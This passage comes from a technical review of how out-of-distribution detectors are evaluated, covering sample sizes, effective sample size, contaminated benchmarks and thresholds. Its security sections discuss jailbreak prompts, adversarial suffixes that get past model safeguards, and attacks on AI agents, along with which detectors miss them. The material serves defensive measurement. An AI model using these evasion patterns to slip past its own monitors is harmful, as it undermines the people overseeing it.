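| 10 | 88.0% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The altered images have tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The plants were easiest to detect, which the team attributes to how much they resemble one another.

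Twenty OOD inputs can therefore be enough, but the experiment varied only the size of the groups and drew each group entirely from one dataset, so the OOD groups were always 100% OOD. Even then, detecting subtle differences required much larger groups. In a comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble it, the standard MMD test detected the difference in all trials with 1,000 images per group but in only 15% of trials with 50, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

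Guille-Escuret and colleagues developed CADet to score one image at a time because they consider it impractical in real-world use to require a group of inputs from a single distribution. CADet makes many random alterations of the image, then measures how similar they are to one another and to altered ID images that the developer has set aside. Its scores don't depend on how many other test inputs are OOD.

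### Five OOD inputs in a batch of 10,000

Suppose a security team runs a detector on a batch of 10,000 events, five of which are attacks. The batch is large enough for all three methods, but only 0.05% of it is OOD.

The effect on MMD follows from its definition. If a share π of the test group is OOD and the rest is ordinary ID data, then:

MMD²(ID, mixed group) = π² × MMD²(ID, pure OOD group)

A group that is half attacks keeps a quarter of the signal of a pure attack group, and a group with five attacks in 10,000 inputs keeps one part in four million. Random variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so a group of n inputs with m attacks is about as informative as a pure group of m²/n attacks. In a batch of 10,000, 5,000 attacks are therefore equivalent to a pure group of about 2,500, and five attacks are equivalent to about 0.0025. The batch would need about 450 attacks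 to match a pure group of 20.

Splitting the batch into 500 groups of 20 doesn't solve this. If the attacks are scattered, most groups that contain any will have one attack and 19 benign events. But if all five attacks come from one account and the team tests each account's events separately, one group may be made up almost entirely of attacks. The grouping then matters more than the number of attacks. Even a successful test shows only that a group is unusual, so someone still has to find the attacks in it.

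Linear revision doesn't fail as obviously. Five attacks contribute 0.05% of the rows in the regression, so the weights will usually be close to those from benign data alone. A difference of Δ between the average original scores of ID and OOD inputs adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance of the scores. This term is 500 times smaller with five attacks in 10,000 inputs than with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so features that separate attacks from benign events improve the regression's fit far less. The revised scores might still be better than the original ones, but the team could then get nearly the same weights from benign data before deployment.

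With OT-DETECTOR, chance variation in the ID data can hide the effect of the five OOD inputs. In a batch of 10,000 images with 1,000 equally common classes, the label "dog" has room for ten images, but the number of real dogs typically varies by about three. If 50 foxes also match "dog" best, they overfill the label, and the detector has to send much of their mass to other labels at a higher transport cost. If there is one fox and only seven dogs, the fox fits easily. The equal label totals could also cause problems in deployment, where some benign classes may be thousands of times more common than others.

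A benchmark that is half OOD may therefore overstate how well all three methods work. It gives them thousands of OOD inputs, often from a single dataset, so these inputs form a large, distinctive group that a detector can use to adjust its scores even without labels.

Fan and colleagues address the concern about a single dataset by mixing up to four OOD datasets in one test. Linear revision improved the results for every combination. They also varied the share of OOD inputs, but the lowest share was 5%, which is 100 times the share in the security example.

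### Claims that a small OOD share is enough

Two other teams argue that their methods can cope with few OOD inputs. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, studied generative models, which estimate how likely an image is but often rate OOD images as more likely than ID images. Their method uses batch normalization, a step inside the network that subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. Both usually come from the training data. When the team calculated them from the test batch instead, the estimated likelihood of OOD images fell sharply, while that of ID images hardly changed.

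The test mixes test images with ID training images, with test images making up a share r of the batch. It measures how much an image's likelihood changes between a low r and a high r. As r approaches zero, the training images determine the batch's mean and standard deviation, and the batch effect disappears.

Song and colleagues report that the method works well even when the higher r is only 0.15, and conclude that it can reliably detect OOD images that form a small portion of the test data. However, they drew the test images in each batch from a single dataset, so for an OOD dataset r = 0.15 means that 15% of the batch was OOD, which is 300 times the share in the security example. A random batch of 100 events from that example has a 95% chance of containing no attacks, and if it does contain one, the other 99 events will usually be benign.

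*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaODD, a detector that measures the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in a memory of ID training data. When AdaODD confidently flags an input as OOD, it adds that input to the memory with a larger weight, which makes it more likely to flag similar inputs later. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its average FPR95 was 7.2%, compared with 30.8% for the same kind of detector without the updates.

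The AdaODD team says that even a few OOD samples can greatly reduce the miss rate. Their evidence is a one-dimensional simulation in which the detector received correctly labelled OOD samples before the test. In real use, the detector has to rely on its own flags. With five attacks in 10,000 events and a false-alarm rate of 5%, almost all of those flags would be false alarms. In the ImageNet experiments, the detector added every flagged input to its memory. Doing the same with these events would fill the memory with benign ones and could make the detector flag more of them. For CIFAR-10, the team set a stricter condition for adding inputs, which should reduce this problem but may also keep some attacks out of the memory.

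The team rejected a variant that compared an input's distance to known ID data with its distance to known OOD data. Its FPR95 was 0.9% when the team supplied real OOD samples equal to 10% of the test set, but 99.8% when it had to collect its own from low-confidence inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to wrongly labelled inputs and the lack of any OOD examples at the start. AdaODD avoids the second problem because it works as an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector until it has flagged an input.

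A team with 20 attacks can test whether a batch-based detector depends on the OOD share. It first puts each attack in its own batch with 1,999 benign events, a share of 0.05%, and counts how many attacks the detector catches. It then repeats the test with ten attacks and 1,990 benign events per batch, a share of 0.5%. The batch size and the attacks stay the same, so a large difference in the detection rate would suggest that the OOD share is the cause.

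## Why are OOD samples scarce in security, and what does that do to reported results?

That check requires 20 attacks of a kind the detector hasn't seen before, which a security team may not have. Public security datasets contain thousands or even millions of attack samples, but many of these are close variants of a few attacks, so a large test set can contain little evidence about how well a detector finds new ones.

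### Why new attacks are hard to collect

Once a team has recorded enough examples of a new attack to train on, later examples are ID. Even familiar attacks can be rare in ordinary traffic. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched about 19,700 real chatbot prompts for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. They found 54, or 0.27%. They read only the 1,200 or so prompts that drew a toxic answer from a test model, so they may have missed jailbreaks that failed on that model.

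Companies that see real attacks often can't share the data. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on model providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this, so they simulated ten months of attacks using archived copies of a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. A company that suffers a breach may also have legal or commercial reasons to keep its logs private.

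Labelling takes expert time. Piet and colleagues took 2,674 prompts that an earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks, discarded 1,036 with keyword filters, and checked the other 1,638 by hand. Only about 900 of those were jailbreaks that would work with many harmful requests. The rest included role-play stories, harmful requests with no jailbreak, and harmless prompts.

Experts also have to decide what counts as an attack. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, study attacks on AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use software tools. They count a session as malicious only if their sensors recorded the attack taking effect. When they also counted sessions that contained an attack with no recorded effect, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the detector and the evidence it used.

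Samples also go out of date because attackers change their methods. When Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Finally, many samples are variants of the same attack. In the jailbreak dataset, 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 exploits, pieces of text that an attacker can combine with almost any harmful request. Piet and colleagues gave each copy of an exploit a different request, so the prompts all look different, but each exploit appears 39 times on average. Malware authors also create variants when they encrypt or repackage a program to disguise it. Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAD-OOD* that a single variant therefore can't represent its whole family.

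The table compares the number of samples with the number of different attacks in five studies. One of them, *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (Corsini and Yang, 2023), tests on network flows, each of which summarises one exchange between computers. Another, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), tests jailbreak detectors. Some totals are sums of the counts for each type of attack.

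| Study | Attack samples | Source of the samples | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsini and Yang | About 3 million flows | 13 types of attack | Not stated |
| Ige and colleagues | Not stated | Number of new malware families not stated | Not stated |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 3,730 prompts for three models, 3,272 for a fourth | 12 families using about eight techniques | 500 from each of two sources, to measure false alarms |
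| Piet and colleagues | 3,900 prompts | 76 exploits for 3,000 of them, online forums for most of the rest | 19,650 |
| King and colleagues | 1,358 sessions | 17 threat models in seven families | 43 to 529 sessions without a recorded attack, per type of attack |

Even these counts may overstate the variety of attacks. For example, three of the 12 jailbreak families use the same persuasion technique and differ only in which language model wrote the prompts.

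### Network intrusion: three million flows from 13 types of attack

Corsini and Yang trained a neural network to recognise benign traffic and three types of attack from a 2018 dataset. They tested six OOD detectors on the dataset's other eight attack types, and repeated the experiment with two other sets of training attacks. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID traffic, which included the attack types used in training.

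The best detector overall measured how far a flow was from its neighbours in the training data. In the first experiment, with ordinary training, it caught 83.9% of the unseen attack flows, but the rate varied widely by attack. It caught every flow from two of the attacks and only 1% of the flows from another, a denial-of-service attack.

In the second experiment, the same detector caught 59.5% of the flows, but its average detection rate across the eight attacks was 82%. The figures differ because half the flows came from one attack, and the detector caught only 20% of those. The 59.5% is the right figure for someone who expects future attacks in the same proportions, but a tester who wants to know about new types of attack has only eight examples, however many flows they produced.

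Scarcity also affected which attacks were tested. Corsini and Yang left out attacks with only a few flows and used them to tune two of the detectors instead. They did the same with infiltration, an attack type that neither the neural network nor the OOD detectors handled well. The reported detection rates therefore exclude infiltration and some of the rarest attacks.

Combining detectors raised the total detection rate. When any one of 12 detector and network combinations could flag a flow, the rate was between 93.3% and 99.1% in the three experiments, including tests on attacks from a 2017 dataset. But the false-alarm rate on benign traffic rose from 5% to as much as 36%, which would overwhelm an operator if attacks were rare. A smaller combination of three detectors detected 92.3% to 96.7% of attacks with about half the false alarms.

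The results on the 2017 attacks are also less impressive than they look. Those attacks came from a different network, and the detectors rejected more than 70% of that network's benign traffic too. The detectors may have been reacting more to the unfamiliar network than to the attacks, and Corsini and Yang themselves see signs of experimental bias.

*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, by Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, also shows how much the threshold matters. They trained a network on benign traffic and known malware, then tested it on traffic from other malware. They compared ODIN with GradBP, which measures how much training on the input would change the network.

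| Share of all flows rejected | ODIN: detection rate | ODIN: false-alarm rate | GradBP: detection rate | GradBP: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 33% |

With GradBP, the classifier reached 99% accuracy on the traffic it accepted, but only by rejecting about half of all traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, GradBP missed 70% of the new malware traffic. Missed malware is especially dangerous here because the classifier usually labels it benign. In one test with ODIN, it labeled 659 of the 661 missed flows benign.

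The rejection rate also depends on the proportion of flows that are OOD. The figures in the table imply that about a quarter of the test flows were OOD. In normal operation, almost all traffic would be ID, so rejecting 10% of flows would mean a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

### Variants don't replace new attacks

When new attacks are scarce, a tester can substitute altered versions of known ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested this on a corrected release of the 2017 dataset, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. Four classifiers still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of known attacks after the strongest alterations tested. Zaro then removed one attack family at a time from the training data and measured how well the classifiers caught it.

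| Classifier | Average detection rate on unseen families |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost, another method based on decision trees | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data | 22.8% |

These models are ordinary attack classifiers rather than OOD detectors, but neither anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic nor a simple method for recognising unknown classes closed the gap. Altered attacks can show whether small changes easily fool a detector, but they are poor evidence that it will catch a new family, however many are generated.

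Holding out a family is a better test, but the number of families still limits what it can show. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) withholds two classes of attack to check its OOD score's assumption that new attacks spread more widely through the network's features than known classes do. Both withheld classes did, but other attack classes might not.

### Malware: a high AUROC with no sample count

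MAD-OOD, the detector that Ige and colleagues propose, learns to place the files of each known malware family around a central point. It treats a file as OOD if the file is more than one standard deviation from the centre of every known family. Its main result is an AUROC of 0.911 on new malware, and its AUROCs on four other datasets range from 0.837 to 0.906.

Without the number of OOD files, a reader can't tell how precise the 0.911 is. If ID files are plentiful, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.044 for 20 independent OOD files and 0.004 for 2,000. If the OOD files come from only a few families, the uncertainty about how well the detector would do on a new family could be much larger.

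The paper doesn't clearly report the false-alarm rate either. One table lists 94% as MAD-OOD's false positive rate, which would make the detector useless, but another lists the same number for the same dataset as the true positive rate. The first label is probably a mistake. The detection rule could still raise many false alarms. If the distances within each family follow a bell curve, about 32% of known files will be more than one standard deviation from their own family's centre. The detector would flag these files unless they were close enough to another family's centre.

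The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. The table gives outlier exposure an AUROC of 0.247, far worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would raise this to 0.753, so someone may have read them in the wrong direction. Ige and colleagues claim that their method doesn't need OOD data for training, yet they describe training and validation sets that include some OOD samples. If those samples came from the same families as the test samples, the families weren't new to the detector.

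### Jailbreaks: AUROC hides missed families

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal calculations to recognise jailbreaks. They ran the detectors on four chat models and set the thresholds using prompts from real users. The table shows results for two of the detectors, MTK and a linear probe, on two of the models, averaged over the 12 jailbreak families. MTK compares each prompt's internal representation with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the same 1,600 prompts.

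| Detector and chat model | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |

The false-alarm rates are targets, and the actual rates differed slightly. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest AUROC in the study but missed more than four-fifths of the jailbreaks at the stricter threshold. The linear probe had a lower AUROC on the same model but caught 41.6% of the jailbreaks at that threshold, more than twice as many as MTK. This was the best result for any of the four detectors at that threshold, and it still missed more than half of the jailbreaks.

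These averages give every family equal weight, but the families range from 19 prompts to 500. On Llama-2, MTK detected 14 of the 19 prompts (73.7%) in the smallest family at the 5% threshold. Even if those prompts are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 51% to 88%.

Benign samples are limited too. With 500 benign prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate is only five prompts. The kind of benign prompt also matters. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 curated instructions to set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on real-user prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%. Setting the threshold on 200 real-user prompts didn't cause the same problem, so they attribute the excess to the kind of prompt rather than the small number.

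### When 500 prompts share one request

In one of the 12 families, all 500 prompts contain the same harmful request. They differ mainly in the suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to get past the model's safeguards. A detector may therefore score them so similarly that all 500 fall on the same side of the threshold.

On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of this family when it wrongly flagged 5.4% of the benign prompts. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 11 more of the 500 benign prompts (7.6% in total) raised the detection rate to 100%. If the 500 jailbreaks were independent and the threshold fixed, the standard error of the 11.4% detection rate would be 1.4 points. That standard error is a poor guide to how the detector would do against a different request or with a slightly different threshold.

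On another model, Mistral, the detection rate for this family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts Tehabsim and colleagues chose, even though the test prompts stayed the same.

To check whether the single request caused the low detection rates, they built 850 new prompts with the same kind of attack but a different request in each.

| Chat model | Original 500 prompts, one request | 850 different requests | The same 850 requests without the suffix |
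|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

These are MTK's detection rates at the 5% threshold. They hardly changed when the requests varied, so the original results weren't peculiar to one request. Removing the suffix made the prompts much easier to detect on both Llama models, which suggests the suffix was the main problem there. The original 500 prompts couldn't have shown this. The new set still contains only one kind of attack, so its 850 requests don't show how the detector would handle another.

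Adding examples of the missed family to the detector's reference prompts can improve detection of that family but reduce detection of others, and a test on that family alone wouldn't show the reduction. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the missed family, MTK's detection rate for that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the missed family.

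### A detector that keeps up with gradual change

Piet and colleagues split their data by date. They trained a detector on the first month, then retrained it every week using its own predictions as labels. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for a detector they never retrained. The dataset had 19,650 benign prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% was about 20 prompts, and they could measure it much better than with 500 benign prompts.

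Splitting the data by date is realistic, but not every later attack is new. Popular exploits stay in use for months, so many later prompts contain text the detector has already seen. New exploits also tended to resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly and learn from them.

By contrast, the retrained detector missed most of the successful attacks from two automated methods that weren't in the dataset. Piet and colleagues generated 32 suffixes with one method and 24 with the other, then combined each suffix with 50 harmful requests to make 1,600 and 1,200 prompts. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught only 10% for one method and 14% for the other.

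They also tested active monitoring, a second system that checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If a prompt draws a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks by the two methods. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, worse than the retrained detector.

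The two systems therefore swap ranks between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The difference is large, but it comes from only two attack methods, so we can't tell from the 2,800 prompts how often the ranking would reverse with other methods.

### AI agents: holding out whole families

King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions in which an AI agent worked on a task, some of which included an attack. They collected the agent's messages, tool descriptions and system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files or use the network. An attack that leaves no trace in the agent's messages may still show up in its system calls.

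They grouped the attacks into seven families based on an established list of security risks. For each family, they trained the detectors on the other six and tested them on that family. They also held out benign sessions from the same hosts as the held-out attacks. Otherwise, a detector could seem to recognise benign behaviour when it was really recognising a familiar host.

The best detector, a small language model fine-tuned on system-call data, had an average AUROC of 0.922 on unseen families. A widely used set of hand-written rules scored 0.572, only slightly better than guessing. When King and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence, four other detectors scored between 0.810 and 0.874 on unseen families. When the training data included examples of every family, the average over ten detectors ranged from 0.834 to 0.982, depending on the type of attack. These figures cover different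 sets of detectors, so they show only roughly how much harder unseen families are.

The seven families contain between 35 and 508 malicious sessions, but each contributes one-seventh of the average, even though the smallest family's score is less certain than the largest's. Equal weighting keeps one common attack from dominating the result, as it could in Corsini and Yang's totals. King and colleagues also calculated their standard errors by resampling groups of related sessions instead of individual ones, so that many recordings of one attack wouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

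Their main results are all AUROC values, and the jailbreak results show that a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss most attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Some types of attack also have too few comparison sessions to measure a 1% rate separately. With 43 sessions, one false alarm is already a rate of 2.3%.

Unfamiliar benign behaviour can also be a problem. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with a different agent and tested the detectors on known attack families. One detector's average AUROC was only 0.662. They traced the drop to one feature, the number of temporary files the agent used. The first agent created such files in every session, but the new agent used none in 57% of its sessions.

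### Which attacks count as new?

Results for held-out families depend on how researchers define a family. Corsini and Yang describe attacks on two network protocols, FTP and SSH, as variants of each other. After ordinary training on three attacks, including the FTP one, their six detectors caught between 48% and 100% of the SSH attack. They caught between 0% and 60% of it when the three training attacks included neither the FTP nor the SSH attack.

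Perhaps surprisingly, detection was better with a similar attack in the training data. An OOD detector checks for differences from everything the model was trained on, and changing the training attacks changes how the network represents all traffic. A detection rate for an unseen attack therefore describes a particular combination of known and unseen attacks. Testing on more flows from the SSH attack wouldn't show how well detection works with another combination.

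None of the five studies in the first table reports how its main results change when the same detector is tested on fewer attacks, so they don't show that a smaller test set makes a fixed detector perform worse. Nguyen and colleagues varied the training set instead of the test set. Results in these studies differ widely between attack families and between thresholds, and a tester could mistake those differences for an effect of sample size if a smaller test set also contained different families.

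## Can a large OOD benchmark pick the wrong detector?

Large image benchmarks can also contain many samples of only a few kinds. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 10,000 photographs of house numbers and it misses 10% of them. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the tester has a precise estimate of the miss rate on house numbers but has learned very little about how the detector would handle animals, textures or X-rays.

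### How many independent samples is a benchmark worth?

A detector tends to catch or miss similar images together. If it misses one photograph of a fur seal, it will probably miss the next one too, so the second photograph adds little information about how well the detector performs on OOD images in general.

Suppose a test set has n images in equal groups of m, such as classes or datasets. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two images from the same group. If σ² is the variance of a single score, the total for one group has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The measured miss rate then has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent images. The number of independent images that would give the same precision is:

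effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 images in 50 groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 10,000/20.9, or about 480. The standard error of a 10% miss rate is then 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if the images were independent.

| Images | Groups | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 478 | 100 |
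| 100,000 | 50 | 498 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3,448 | 952 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At ρ = 0.1, collecting ten times as many images from the same 50 groups adds only about 20 to the effective size, which cannot exceed 50/0.1 = 500 however many images are collected. At the same correlation, 10,000 attacks from one family are equivalent to about ten independent attacks, half as many as 20 attacks from 20 different families would provide. The three million network flows from 13 types of attack would be equivalent to at most 130 independent flows.

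The correlation depends on how much the miss rate differs between groups. If group miss rates have a standard deviation of τ around an average of p, then ρ = τ²/(p(1 − p)). For an average miss rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

The formula applies to claims about new groups, and it assumes that the groups in the test are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. Benchmark datasets aren't chosen that way, so even the effective size may be too high. But if a tester only wants the miss rate for the same 50 kinds of image in the same proportions, all 10,000 images count in full.

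### Redrawing the images or retraining the network

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, compared how much results depend on the choice of OOD images and on training details that papers often omit. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested seven detectors on each, using images of house numbers and the other CIFAR dataset as OOD data. Every test used 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images.

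They had more OOD images than they needed, so they drew 100 random samples of 10,000 images each. They also retrained the classifiers with ten different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other random choices in training. In another experiment, they split the ID data into training and test images in ten different ways.

| What changed | Versions | Gap between highest and lowest AUROC, by detector and test |
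|---|---|---|
| Random draw of OOD images | 100 | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Training seed | 10 | 1.0 to 50.0 points |
| Split of the ID data | 10 | 1.1 to 22.8 points |

The comparison probably understates the difference, because the gap between highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of versions, and there were ten times as many draws as seeds.

Redrawing the images hardly affected the rankings either. In Szyc and colleagues' supplementary results, only two detectors swapped places by AUROC, in one of the four tests, and their averages were 0.04 points apart. But with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, changing only the seed could move a nearest-neighbour detector from first place to last, even though the classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the seeds.

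In that test, the detectors that use a network's internal features were much less stable than those that use only its class scores. Szyc and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature-based detectors have to model about 2,000 features from only 5,000 training images per class. Detectors that use class scores can also be unstable. In a test on news articles, the AUROC of the largest-probability detector varied by 35.7 points over eight seeds.

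These variations are large compared with the differences that decide benchmark rankings. In eight comparisons from the first OpenOOD benchmark, the best detector beat the runner-up by 0.1 to 2.5 AUROC points. Testing with 10,000 images is enough to measure a gap of that size for one trained network, but the detectors may rank differently on another network with the same accuracy.

A team that has already trained its network doesn't have to average over seeds, because it will deploy only that network. But it has to compare the detectors on that network rather than rely on a published ranking. With only a few dozen OOD images, the results also depend much more on which images are drawn than they did here. Going from 10,000 images to 20 would multiply the standard deviations by about 22, to between 2.5 and 6 points.

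### How often does the better detector win?

Researchers in open-set recognition often split the classes into known and unknown at random, repeat the test with up to five splits and average the results. Each test may use thousands of images, but five splits are a tiny sample of the possible ones, because there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 known classes from ImageNet's 1,000.

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) examined whether five trials are enough. They tested five detection methods on several datasets of colour images, with 1,000 of these simulations each. To imitate a typical paper, they then drew five of these results per method, averaged them and recorded which method came first, repeating this 10,000 times.

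Five trials were too few to produce a consistent winner. ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but temperature scaling (ODIN without its changes to the image) and OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to the classifier) also had a substantial chance on every dataset and metric. For AUPR-out on TinyImageNet, all five methods, including the largest-probability baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning, compared with 20% each if the winner were chosen at random.

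Suppose one detector's average AUROC is truly 1 point higher than another's, and each detector's results have a standard deviation of 3 points between trials. With five independent trials each, the worse detector has the higher measured average about 30% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 49 trials each. Testing on more images in each trial would hardly help if most of the variation comes from the class split and the training.

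Kirchheim and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of five fixed splits of a handwritten-digit dataset and found that AUROC varied considerably both within and between splits. Agreeing on a standard set of splits would therefore make papers easier to compare but wouldn't remove the variation within each split.

They also counted how many trials a significance test needed to detect a difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairs, and even 1,000 weren't enough for several others. The true numbers may be higher, because if the team ran the test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, some of those results will be false positives.

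On the other hand, the winning probabilities may overstate the role of luck in a careful paper. The team seems to have drawn each method's five trials separately. A researcher who runs every method on the same five splits and trained networks removes the variation the methods share, and so can detect smaller differences.

### When OOD test images contain ID objects

Collecting more images doesn't fix an OOD test set that contains ID objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, they also checked 400 random images from each of the most common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last column below is the miss rate for a perfect detector, one that flags every true OOD image and accepts 95% of the images with ID objects.

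| OOD test set | Images in the full set | Images with ID objects | Miss rate of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 9,822 | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 700,000 | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 41.6% | 40% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 50,000 | 32.1% | 30% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 2.5% | 2% |

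Some of these errors come from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are accidental, as when a picture labelled "sky" contains an aeroplane. The counts depend on a strict definition, which treats an image as ID if any known object is visible, even in the background. A tester who wants the detector to flag an unfamiliar animal even when a known object, such as a bowl of oranges, is beside it would count fewer errors.

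SSB-hard has 49,000 images, so the standard error of the measured miss rate is only about 0.2 points, but that rate could still be tens of points too high. The sample of 400 images was enough to reveal an error that large, because its standard error is at most 2.5 points.

Contamination can also make the worse detector score higher. Suppose detector A misses 10% of true OOD images and detector B misses 20%. A is better at recognising background objects, so it accepts 95% of the images with ID objects, while B accepts 60%. On a set with SSB-hard's mix, A's measured miss rate would be 45% and B's would be 37%, so the benchmark would rank B above A.

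Bitterwolf and colleagues show individual images where this happens. In one, a vision transformer correctly recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker network misclassified the same image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct OOD detection.

On the vision transformer, removing the images with ID objects from the Species sample lowered the miss rate by 25.6 points for the largest-probability detector and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector. For Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning the data widened the gap between these two detectors without reversing their order, but a smaller real advantage could easily disappear in the uncleaned data.

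### A good average with a 98% miss rate for one class

Because NINCO has 64 classes, a tester can check a detector's miss rate on each class as well as the average. The Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer had the lowest average miss rate, but it missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. It also missed 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the doughnuts.

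The seals can be recognised. A similar network trained on a much larger set of ImageNet classes, including fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly.

The effective sample size can be very small when classes differ this much. Suppose the class miss rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation within a class is then 0.43, and NINCO's 5,879 images give only about as much precision as 150 independent ones. The standard error for a new mix of classes is 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 if all the images were independent. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of miss rates across classes, so that readers can look up the kinds of OOD input that matter to them.

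They also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, which any good detector should flag. The ViM detector, which combines a network's features with its class scores, did well on NINCO with the vision transformer. It caught all the plain black images but missed every white one and 46% of the grey ones. The Mahalanobis detector on another network, ConvNeXt, also had a good average on NINCO but missed every black, white and grey image. A faulty or covered camera can produce images like these. Testing either detector on a single white image would have revealed a weakness that didn't show up in tests on thousands of photographs.

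### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

A large benchmark can also be misleading when detectors learn from OOD data. These detectors are usually tested on held-out images from the OOD dataset they learned from, which prevents them from scoring well just by memorising images. But a detector can still score well by learning to recognise that particular dataset, even if it can't recognise unfamiliar images in general.

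Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference by holding out whole datasets. For each OOD dataset, they fitted one detector on half of its images and another on images from all the other OOD datasets, then tested both on the other half of that dataset. They call the average difference in AUROC the inflation.

The experiment used 11 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and six types of CIFAR-100 classifier with six OOD datasets. These are some of the average AUROCs:

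| What the detector learns from OOD data | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

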